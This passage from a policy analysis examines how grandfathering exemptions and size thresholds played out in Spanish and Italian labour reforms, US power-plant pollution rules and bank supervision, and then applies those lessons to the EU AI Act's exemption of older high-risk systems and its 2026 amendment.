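AI developers could respond to a broader rule as Spanish firms did and choose a category with lighter duties. They could also test the newly covered models no more thoroughly than before.

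### Whether the 2021 reform fits the theory

Saint-Paul's model does not explain Spain's 2021 reform. A quarter of employees were on temporary contracts, so temporary workers and the unemployed could have been a majority only if unemployment had reached about 33 percent, but it was lower. Saint-Paul also expected a new majority to extend flexible contracts to everyone, whereas the reform restricted them.

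But the reform does fit his basic argument that protected workers accept change only when it leaves their own terms alone, since permanent workers gave up nothing in 2021. Under the buffer theory, they should have resisted losing the temporary workers who shielded them, but intermittent workers and recent permanent hires can still absorb much of the risk. This may be one reason the unions could agree to the reform, although there is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way.

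Spain's 2021 reform levelled up contractual protection by moving many people onto permanent contracts. But those contracts protected workers less than permanent contracts had in 1984, because the 2012 reform had reduced compensation for unfair dismissal. Over the whole period, Spain therefore levelled both up and down, as the American airlines did with pay.

### Italy's Jobs Act

Italy weakened permanent contracts themselves, but only for new hires. Under a 2015 reform known as the Jobs Act, every permanent contract signed since March of that year has offered severance that rises steadily with length of service (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2015). The law also narrowed the range of compensation judges could award. Workers hired earlier kept the old rules, under which courts could more often order employers to reinstate them.

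The gradual increase was meant to avoid the sudden rise in dismissal costs that led Spanish firms to replace temporary workers. Bentolila and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme for Spain, with severance rising from 12 to 36 days' pay per year of service. In their example, the extra cost of keeping one worker for ten years instead of hiring five in succession would have fallen from 296 days' pay to 130.

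In Italy, workers who leave an older job for a new employer generally lose the older protection, so they have a reason to stay. Saint-Paul's model assumes for the same reason that protected workers don't look for other jobs. Owners of exempt older AI systems similarly have a reason not to redesign them.

Italy's Constitutional Court later restored some protection for newer workers. In 2018 it ruled that the law could not base compensation on length of service alone, which gave judges back some discretion. In 2024 it allowed reinstatement when the economic reason an employer gave for a dismissal turned out not to exist. The rulings narrowed the gap by raising newer workers' protection, and those workers did not have to win a vote or a strike first.

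Italy's largest union confederation, the CGIL, tried to repeal the 2015 dismissal rules through a referendum in June 2025. Nearly nine in ten of those who voted supported repeal, but the result was not binding because only about 30 percent of the electorate took part, short of the required majority.

By then, workers on the newer terms may have been a majority of permanent employees. If 7 percent of the older group had left their jobs each year, and firms had replaced them all, those on the newer terms would have passed half within ten years. But the turnout requirement also counted pensioners, the self-employed and others the law did not affect, and opponents could help defeat the proposal by not voting. In the American carmakers' contract votes, by contrast, only union members covered by the contract could vote.

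## Old power plants and mid-sized banks: exemptions in two earlier safety regimes

Workers on a lower pay scale or a weaker contract could vote, strike or go to court to improve their terms, but people who live downwind of an exempt power plant or keep their money in a lightly supervised bank have fewer ways to object. The owners of the plant or bank also gain from the exemption. Two older American safety regimes had exemptions like these. In the 1970s Congress set strict pollution limits for new power plants but exempted existing ones, many of which were still running 40 years later. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, and a bank with assets between those two amounts failed five years later.

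### Strict limits for new plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages people's lungs and causes acid rain. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, large boilers built or modified after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Congress left older boilers to state regulators.

The gap widened in 1977, when Congress also required large new boilers to remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that their fuel would otherwise produce. In practice, owners had to install a scrubber, which strips the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. State limits on older boilers were generally much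 looser.

The 1977 amendments also created new source review, a permit process for new plants and for existing plants whose owners make a major modification that raises emissions. An owner could keep the exemption by leaving an old plant alone or making routine repairs, but would lose it by rebuilding the plant.

Congress had practical and political reasons to exempt existing plants. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) notes that adding new technology to old equipment is often prohibitively expensive, and that exempt owners have less reason to oppose a bill. Legislators also expected the exemption to end on its own, because they thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

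Baker was wrong. More than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke report in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) that by 2012 more than three-quarters of the country's coal capacity was over 30 years old, and nearly a fifth was over 50.

### Why owners kept old plants

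The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the underlying incentive in 1982, using cars as an example. Stricter fuel-economy rules make new cars more expensive, which raises the price of used cars, so owners wait longer before scrapping them. The same reasoning applies to power plants.

Suppose an old 100-megawatt plant costs $25 million to run this year, and $1 million more each year as it wears out. A new plant without a scrubber would cost $30 million a year, including repayment of its construction costs, so the owner replaces the old one after five years. Now suppose the law requires a scrubber on the new plant only. A scrubber that costs $50 million to install and $1 million a year to run adds about $5 million a year, if the installation cost is repaid over 30 years at 7 percent interest. The new plant then costs $35 million a year, so the owner waits ten years instead of five.

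The delay can increase total pollution for a long time. Suppose the old plant emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, a new plant without a scrubber emits 4,000, and a new plant with one emits 1,000. If the scrubber rule means the old plant is replaced after ten years instead of five, emissions over those ten years total 100,000 tons with the rule and 70,000 without it. After that, the rule reduces emissions by 3,000 tons a year, so it takes another ten years to make up the difference.

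An exempt plant is also cheaper to run, because a scrubber needs maintenance and raises fuel use by about 2 percent. Electricity companies generally use their cheapest plants first, so they run exempt plants for more hours. New plants also had to wait for permits, which took 496 days on average for coal boilers between 2002 and 2014.

Bushnell and Wolfram point out that, for most of the twentieth century, regulators set electricity prices to cover utilities' costs. A utility that could immediately pass the whole cost of a scrubber on to its customers would have had no reason to delay replacing a plant. But prices adjusted slowly, and some regulators allegedly set the permitted return on investment too low, so utilities still had reasons to avoid building new plants.

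### How much longer the plants lasted

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added about 1,150 hours a year to its operation. These figures imply that 1.6 percent of exempt boilers retired each year, when 4 percent would have done so without the exemption. If those rates stayed constant, half of the exempt boilers would close in 43 years instead of 17.

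Exempt boilers are older than the boilers they are compared with, which makes the exemption's effect hard to isolate. In the 2022 draft of the study, the researchers controlled for age, size and local conditions, and used the fact that new source review began to apply to boilers of different sizes and uses at different times. They also built a database of state sulphur limits to separate the effects of state rules from those of the federal exemption. The exemption made less difference where state limits were strict.

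The harm is much less certain than the delay. The published study estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, on conservative assumptions, while the draft estimated up to $65 billion.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. Bushnell and Wolfram compared counties that met federal air-quality standards with counties that did not, where new plants faced extra costs. Plants in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire, the opposite of what would be expected if the exemption was prolonging plants' lives. But they were less likely to retire if many other counties in the state also failed, which would have made a nearby replacement expensive too. Bushnell and Wolfram called their evidence on retirements "intriguing, but not conclusive". A 1999 study by Arik Levinson found no significant effect of the exemption on the age of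 factories in two other industries, printing and paint manufacturing.

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimate that 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from stricter fuel-economy standards for new cars disappear because people keep used cars longer. A rule that exempts existing products can therefore still achieve most of its purpose. The loss depends on how much the rule adds to the price of a replacement and how long owners can keep the old product working.

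### The dispute over "routine" repairs

A major modification would end a plant's exemption, so a lot of money depended on what counted as one. In 1975 the EPA had decided that maintenance, repair and replacement it considered "routine" did not count. By the early 1980s engineers could refurbish an old plant well enough to preserve its efficiency, and according to Congressional Research Service (2003), this "life extension" became more attractive than building a new plant with pollution controls.

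According to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so much by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of them, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit.

The EPA began to challenge such projects in 1988, when it decided that Wisconsin Electric's planned overhaul of several coal units was not routine. A court largely agreed in 1990. In November 1999 the federal government sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, over work done up to 20 years earlier. The utilities accused the EPA of redefining routine maintenance, and the EPA denied it.

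Strict enforcement could also discourage useful upgrades. In 2000 the utility Detroit Edison wanted to install turbine blades that would save fuel and make two generating units more reliable. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification, and the company agreed to limit the plant's output to avoid adding pollution controls.

From 2002, the George W. Bush administration used this argument to widen the exemption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the policy encouraged some worthwhile modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other modernisation because owners who can refurbish old plants without meeting the new standards have even less reason to replace them. A 2003 rule would have treated equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in a year. At that rate, an owner could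 in principle have rebuilt an entire plant in five years and kept the exemption. According to the National Academies, a court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006.

Bushnell and Wolfram tested whether strict enforcement made plants less efficient. They studied nearly 900 coal units at more than 300 plants, and used plants that already had scrubbers as a control group because losing the exemption would have cost those plants little. In one version of their analysis, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the control group in 1998–2002, when enforcement was strictest. Other versions gave smaller or statistically insignificant results, and fuel efficiency didn't fall measurably in any of them. The published paper, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram 2012), also found lower investment but no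 discernible effect on emissions.

*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) did find an effect on emissions. The study estimated how likely each plant was to face a lawsuit, based partly on its past emissions and investments. Just before the government sued the owners of 46 plants in 1999, emissions fell more at the plants more likely to be sued. The two studies used different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how much enforcement reduced pollution.

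This history fits Hacker's idea of conversion better than drift. Congress left the basic exemption in place after 1977, while officials and judges changed its reach by reinterpreting a few words. The EU AI Act exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, and that condition is also open to reinterpretation.

### What closed the old plants

Congress never repealed the exemption, but it added other rules that covered old plants. Under a 1990 law, power plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. The programme began with the largest boilers and later covered all those above 25 megawatts. Existing plants received some permits for free, based on their fuel use in 1985–1987, and their owners kept receiving them even after a plant closed. This let Congress compensate owners without rewarding them for keeping old plants open. The 1990 law also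 set deadlines that led to limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants after two decades and several lawsuits, as Revesz and Lienke explain in Power Magazine.

Competition from natural gas changed the economics more directly. Almost all new fossil-fuel plants built in the US between 1998 and the early 2000s burned gas, and a gas plant does not need a scrubber. In the earlier example, the scrubber delayed replacement only because the new plant burned coal. Once owners could build a cheap gas plant instead, the exemption protected old coal plants much less. Wind, solar and batteries have added to the competition, and IEEFA (2025), an energy research institute, expected US coal capacity to fall to half its 2011 peak in 2026. Gas became cheaper while pollution rules were tightening, so it is hard to say how many closures each caused.

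Closures have slowed since then. Owners retired 13.7 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2022 but only 2.6 gigawatts in 2025, the least since 2010, according to EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). They had planned to retire 8.5 gigawatts in 2025. The Department of Energy issued emergency orders that kept about 3.2 gigawatts available at five plants, saying the grid might need them. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it.

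In February 2026 the EPA also repealed a 2024 tightening of the mercury limits (EPA, 2026). New source review still treats new and existing plants differently, but the agency has proposed letting owners start some construction before they have a permit, as long as it does not involve equipment that emits pollution (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine "Begin Actual Construction"*). This was still a proposal in July 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). If adopted, it would slightly reduce the advantage of old plants by relaxing the rules for new ones, which is a form of levelling down.

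### The $50 billion line for banks

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) and more liquidity (cash and assets they could quickly sell to meet withdrawals). The Federal Reserve also ran regular stress tests to estimate how the banks would cope with a crisis.

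In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the stricter standards to $250 billion in assets, but allowed the Federal Reserve to apply them to banks with $100 billion or more (Federal Register, 2026). Supporters argued that a bank with $50 billion in assets should not face the same rules as one with $800 billion. The following year, regulators replaced the single class of large banks with four. The table summarises the requirements described in the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026). A bank's international activity and other risks can also affect its class, and the most systemically important banks face further requirements.

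| Bank's assets | Main requirements since 2020 |
|---|---|
| Below $100 billion | No Federal Reserve stress tests or large-bank liquidity rules |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every two years; some liquidity rules |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every year; bank's own test every two years; tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion or more | Both tests every year; stricter liquidity rules; unrealised losses on some securities reduce the bank's capital |

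Unrealised losses are falls in the market value of securities, such as bonds, that a bank still owns. Smaller banks could leave these losses out when calculating their capital, so they could appear better protected than they would be if they had to sell the securities.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was far above the 2010 threshold for the stricter standards, but the 2019 rules put it in the most lightly regulated of the four classes.

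In a review of the failure published on 28 April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to manage risks, and its own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and acting too slowly on those they found. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the new, looser approach also made supervision less effective by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging supervisors to be less assertive.

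RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Critics thought even this gave the 2018 law too much blame. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* agrees with the criticism of the bank's managers and supervisors, but names inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases as the third main cause. Rising rates explain why the bonds lost value, but not why this bank was so poorly prepared, since other banks faced the same rates.

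The law let the Federal Reserve keep strict standards for a bank of this size, and in its review the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the looser regime resulted from its own policy choices as well as the law. A stress test would have exposed the bank's main weakness only if it had simulated a sharp rise in interest rates, and supervisors would then have had to act on the result.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's separate *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also pointed to weaknesses in supervision. Its recommendations included guidance requiring supervisors to assess future risks as well as current financial indicators. There is therefore good evidence that the higher threshold and the rules that followed weakened the bank's protection, but not that they caused it to fail.

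### Banks that stay just below a line

A size threshold gives banks a reason to stop growing before they reach it. Researchers call the resulting cluster of banks just below the threshold "bunching".

The Cleveland Fed looked for bunching in quarterly data from 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion threshold was in force, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. Some imbalance would be expected even without a threshold, because smaller banks are more common than larger ones. But the share fell after regulators removed the threshold, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often as before.

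Banks then bunched below the new thresholds, more strongly at $100 billion than at $250 billion. This makes sense because a bank that reaches $100 billion faces stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time, while one that reaches $250 billion mostly faces tighter versions of rules it already follows. Even so, five banks grew past $100 billion under the new system, compared with four before it.

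Banks appear to avoid only small costs in this way. Alvero, Ando and Xiao used bunching to estimate how much banks would pay to avoid the rules. They estimated that crossing the $10 billion threshold, where an earlier set of Dodd-Frank rules begins, costs a bank 0.41 percent of its annual profits, and that crossing $50 billion costs another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs together came to $4.16 million a year, about the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

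Other evidence suggests that banks avoid the thresholds. Researchers at the New York Fed knew of many anecdotes about banks avoiding the $10 billion line but had seen no systematic evidence, and they provided some in Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016). *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks.

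Avoidance can also harm the people a rule is meant to help. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages lending in poorer areas, and in 1995 regulators began evaluating banks above and below $250 million in assets differently under it. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found that banks bunched below the threshold. Those already near it slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications from low- and moderate-income areas, and other banks did not make up for the lost lending.

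### Moving the lines again

Raising a threshold can exempt far more banks than the banks' own efforts to stay below it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" on risk management from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

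Proposals published in March 2026 would loosen capital rules for large banks and reduce capital requirements overall, but would extend a stricter accounting rule that mattered in the Silicon Valley Bank case to mid-sized banks. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*, more banks would have to count unrealised gains and losses on some securities in their capital. A fact sheet from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes a change intended to show more accurately how well banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets can absorb losses.

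In June 2026 two banking associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise its thresholds in line with growth and inflation since 2019, and to adjust them automatically from then on, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. A fixed threshold gradually covers more banks. For example, a bank with $80 billion in assets that grows by 5 percent a year will pass $100 billion in less than five years, even if the whole economy grows just as fast. Automatic adjustment would prevent this. But if the 2019 thresholds were already too high, as the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank suggests, it would also keep them too high.

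## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: delay and exempted older systems

The EU AI Act exempts older high-risk systems much as American law exempted older power plants. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so systems released in the meantime can become exempt too. The amendment also added two bans and gave older systems a deadline for marking the content they generate.

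### Which systems are high-risk

AI in a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Smuha's introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* gives tools for hiring, detecting exam fraud and predicting crimes as examples of high-risk stand-alone systems used in listed areas.

Companies that develop these systems, which the Act calls providers, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor their systems after sale. Organisations that use them, called deployers, also have duties. Most AI falls outside the high-risk class. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements.

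A provider can also decide that its own system in a listed area is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document this assessment and register the system in an EU database. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, calls this option "possibly the biggest loophole in the AI Act".

Some exemptions apply however risky the system is. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company uses it. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act would cover a police force's use of a military surveillance system for ordinary policing.

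The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a system is released, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company can lose this exemption without selling its system. For example, if a bank builds a hiring tool and its recruiters in the EU start using it, the bank has put the tool into service, and the Act applies.

### How Article 111 works

Article 111 sets out how the Act applies to systems that were on the market before the rules started.

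1. The Act's prohibitions apply to every system, whatever its age.
2. A high-risk system that first reaches the market on or after the start date must comply in full.
3. A high-risk system that reached the market earlier is exempt unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. If it does, the provider must meet all the requirements for a new system, including the assessment before sale.
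4. If an older system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed.
5. AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems have until 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027, according to *Article 111*.

The exemption is therefore temporary for systems intended for public authorities, but for private employers, banks and schools it can last as long as the system does. It covers deployers as well as providers, so a company that uses an exempt hiring tool has no high-risk duties either.

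In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, the EU's data protection board (EDPB) and data protection supervisor (EDPS) objected to exempting older systems. They repeated the objection in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), after the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on it in May 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The table compares the dates it sets with the original ones.

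| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules start for systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules start for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cut-off for exempting systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cut-off for exempting AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

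The original Act set one cut-off date for exempting older systems of both kinds. The amendment instead sets each kind's cut-off at the date its rules start, so the two cut-offs now differ. For AI in products, the amendment delays the rules by one year but extends the exemption to two more years of new systems.

Nobody has published a count of how many systems the delay adds to the exempt group. If the number of high-risk designs on the market grows by 30 percent a year and none is withdrawn, moving the cut-off by 16 months increases the number of exempt designs by about 42 percent, not counting any that companies release early to qualify for the exemption.

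The amendment also explains what counts as an older system. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The provider can keep selling them without further certification as long as the design stays the same. Lawmakers put this explanation in a recital, which guides how courts interpret the law but is not binding.

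The exemption therefore applies to a design rather than to individual copies. A software company can make new copies of an exempt system after the cut-off, at almost no cost, and those copies are exempt too, whereas a utility could not build a new coal plant in 1985 and claim the exemption of an identical one from 1965. This means the exempt group can keep growing after the cut-off, unlike the high tier in a labour contract.

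Continued sales of exempt designs slow the fall in the exempt share. In the earlier example, where the market grew by 10 percent a year and owners kept every exempt system, the exempt share fell to about half in seven years. If exempt designs make up half of new sales, the share is still about three-quarters after seven years and never falls below half.

### A hiring system first sold in November 2027

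Suppose a software company develops a system that ranks job applicants. Hiring is one of the listed areas, and the company doesn't claim that its system is low-risk. The table shows how the rules would apply.

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | The company sells the first copy to a retailer | The system reaches the market 17 days before the cut-off |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start | The company and the retailer are exempt |
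| January 2028 | A rival launches a nearly identical system | The rival must comply in full |
| 2029 | The company sells the unchanged system to 500 more private employers | All of them are exempt |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for public authorities passes | Any version intended for public authorities must comply |
| 2031 | The company redesigns how the system ranks applicants | If the change is significant, the new version must comply in full |

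The Act would have covered this system from its first sale under the original dates. With the new dates, someone the retailer rejects in 2035 may have none of the protections in the high-risk rules, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

By 2031 the company, like the owner of an old power plant, has an incentive not to upgrade. If the redesign would earn an extra €200,000 but complying with the Act would cost €300,000, the company does better by keeping the old version, which leaves applicants without the improved system or the Act's safeguards.

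How long the exemption lasts depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Under the recital, later units are exempt while the design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant change" ends the exemption, so it is unclear whether a small change would end it. Hiring software changes often. A provider may retrain it on new data, or replace its underlying general-purpose model because that model's developer has withdrawn the old version. Courts and regulators could treat either step as routine maintenance or as a new design, much as American officials did with repairs to power plants.

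The exemption will matter less if regulators and courts interpret "significant" design changes broadly. AI has been improving so quickly that a company that froze its product in 2027 would probably lose customers to rivals within a few years. Systems that do a narrow job well enough, such as scoring a standard form, are more likely to stay on the market unchanged.

### Lighter duties and a narrower class

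The amendment also reduced what some covered providers must do. The original Act made compliance easier for small and medium-sized firms, and lawmakers extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large for that category. ECNL says small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover below €150 million, and warns that these limits may rise to 1,000 employees and €200 million.

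Small mid-caps can now submit simplified technical documentation, and regulators must consider their size when judging their quality management. Their maximum fines are the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified form of quality management that was previously available only to the smallest firms.

Lawmakers wanted obligations to increase less sharply when a firm outgrows the smaller category. American banks cluster below size thresholds, which suggests that a smaller increase could reduce the incentive to stay small. But a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its system can do, since a firm with 300 employees could supply the hiring software for thousands of employers.

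The main part of the Act no longer covers AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises an analysis by several civil society groups, argues that machinery law may cover physical injury but was not designed for AI's effects on workers' pace, monitoring or autonomy. Whether workers end up less protected will depend largely on the requirements the Commission writes.

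Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

The Commission had also wanted to end the registration requirement for systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS warned that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without proper analysis. Parliament and the member states' governments kept the requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. According to ECNL, the public entry will no longer include the provider's justification or the countries where the system is available. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

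### Rules that older systems cannot escape

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have no exemption for older systems. They cover providers whose systems are intended to generate such material, and providers whose systems can foreseeably be made to generate it and lack reasonable safeguards. A person who deliberately uses a system to make such material breaks the law even if the provider did not.

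Critics of the amendment disagree about how much weight to give the bans. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, welcomes them for closing a real gap. AlgorithmWatch accepts that the harms are severe but says the bans should not distract from the wider weakening of the law.

A grace period for older generative AI ended on the same date. The Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had four more months. The Commission had proposed six months, according to *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025).

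This slightly loosened the original Act, under which the marking duty would have applied to all systems in August. It was still stricter than the exemption for high-risk systems, because every system would have to comply by December, so providers had no reason to preserve an old design.

Marking content is probably easier to add to a finished product than risk management or human oversight, which may explain why lawmakers set a short deadline for it. But the 2030 deadline for public authorities shows that they thought high-risk systems could also be made to comply, given enough time.

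### The case for delay

The high-risk requirements are broad. A system must be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but the requirements don't specify which tests would prove it. European standards bodies are supposed to supply those details. If a provider follows an approved standard, regulators will presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, each provider has to devise its own way to prove compliance, which a regulator might reject.

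The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because these standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. Lawmakers argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than the benefits justified.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, disputes part of this reasoning. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she explains that the rules could legally have applied without standards, which are voluntary. She considers governments' delay in setting up enforcement structures a more substantial problem, because the Act requires those structures. On this account, member states gained extra time partly because they had missed their own deadlines.

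The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", but asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency. That would have separated the duties that depend on technical standards from those companies could meet without them. Lawmakers instead postponed the high-risk duties together.

Lawmakers did reject the Commission's plan for a movable deadline. Under that plan, the rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, but no later than the fixed dates lawmakers adopted. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they don't guarantee that the standards will be finished in time. Raposo notes that the standards bodies were still working in September 2026 and that providers may still be waiting when the new deadline arrives. Companies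 could then make the same case for another postponement.

### The loophole objection

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption for older systems "a loophole" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He warned that the delay gives companies an incentive to release systems before the rules start, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, expected that a large share of the high-risk systems released before December 2027 would never have to comply.

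These objections are separate. Under the text, some systems will stay exempt indefinitely, at least for private users of systems whose design does not change. The claim that companies will rush to release systems early is a prediction, and with a year left before the first cut-off, there is little evidence for or against it. A company that rushed would save the cost of compliance, but it would commit itself to a design it could not freely improve, and some customers may prefer a system that meets the rules.

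The shortage of standards is a good reason to start the rules later, but not to exempt more systems permanently. Lawmakers could have postponed the rules and still required systems released before December 2027 to comply by, say, 2030. Providers would have had time to use the standards once they existed, and no reason to hurry a product to market to gain an exemption. The best argument against such a deadline is that some providers would withdraw useful products, because redesigning a finished system can cost more than building a compliant one. But lawmakers accepted that risk for systems sold to public authorities.

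The politics roughly fit Pierson's account of concentrated costs. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. Those figures don't measure influence. Civil society groups and the data protection authorities opposed the plan to end registration, and lawmakers dropped it. But civil society groups did not manage to stop the delay or get an end date for the exemption for private systems.

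AlgorithmWatch is also concerned about the precedent. If lawmakers reopen a law before it takes effect, companies can treat that period as a second chance to weaken it. Northwest Airlines similarly reopened the date its pay scales were due to merge before anyone had reached it.

### Which outcomes the changes represent

| Change or exemption | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | Levelling down for 12 or 16 months |
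| Later cut-off for exempting older systems | Levelling down, with no end date for private users |
| Lighter duties for small mid-caps | Levelling down |
| Less information about systems that providers class as not high-risk | Levelling down |
| Machinery moved to its own law | Levelling down, unless the new requirements prove equivalent |
| New bans | Levelling up |
| Content marking by older generative systems | Levelling down for four months, then levelling up |
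| 2030 deadline for public authorities | Persistence until 2030, then levelling up |
| Military and research carve-outs | Persistence |

The rule that one early unit can exempt later ones is harder to classify. Lawmakers described it as a clarification. If courts would have read the original Act the same way, the rule changed nothing and the case counts as persistence. If they would have judged each unit by its own date of sale, the rule created a large new exemption.

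These changes are not drift, because lawmakers rewrote the text. Sorting may follow, with companies launching an unusual number of systems shortly before 2 December 2027. Regulators could struggle to detect this, because exempt providers do not have to register their systems as high-risk. A company may therefore not have to prove when it sold its first unit unless someone challenges the exemption years later.

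## The European compute threshold for general-purpose models

In 2026, lawmakers rewrote much of the AI Act's high-risk regime but left the Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. More models exceed the threshold each year because training runs are getting larger, but more efficient training is also making the models below it more capable.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

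The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and do many other tasks, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation, explains that lawmakers added separate rules for these models after ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. CERRE criticises these rules for relying on a single number, which it says departs from the Act's original technology-neutral design.

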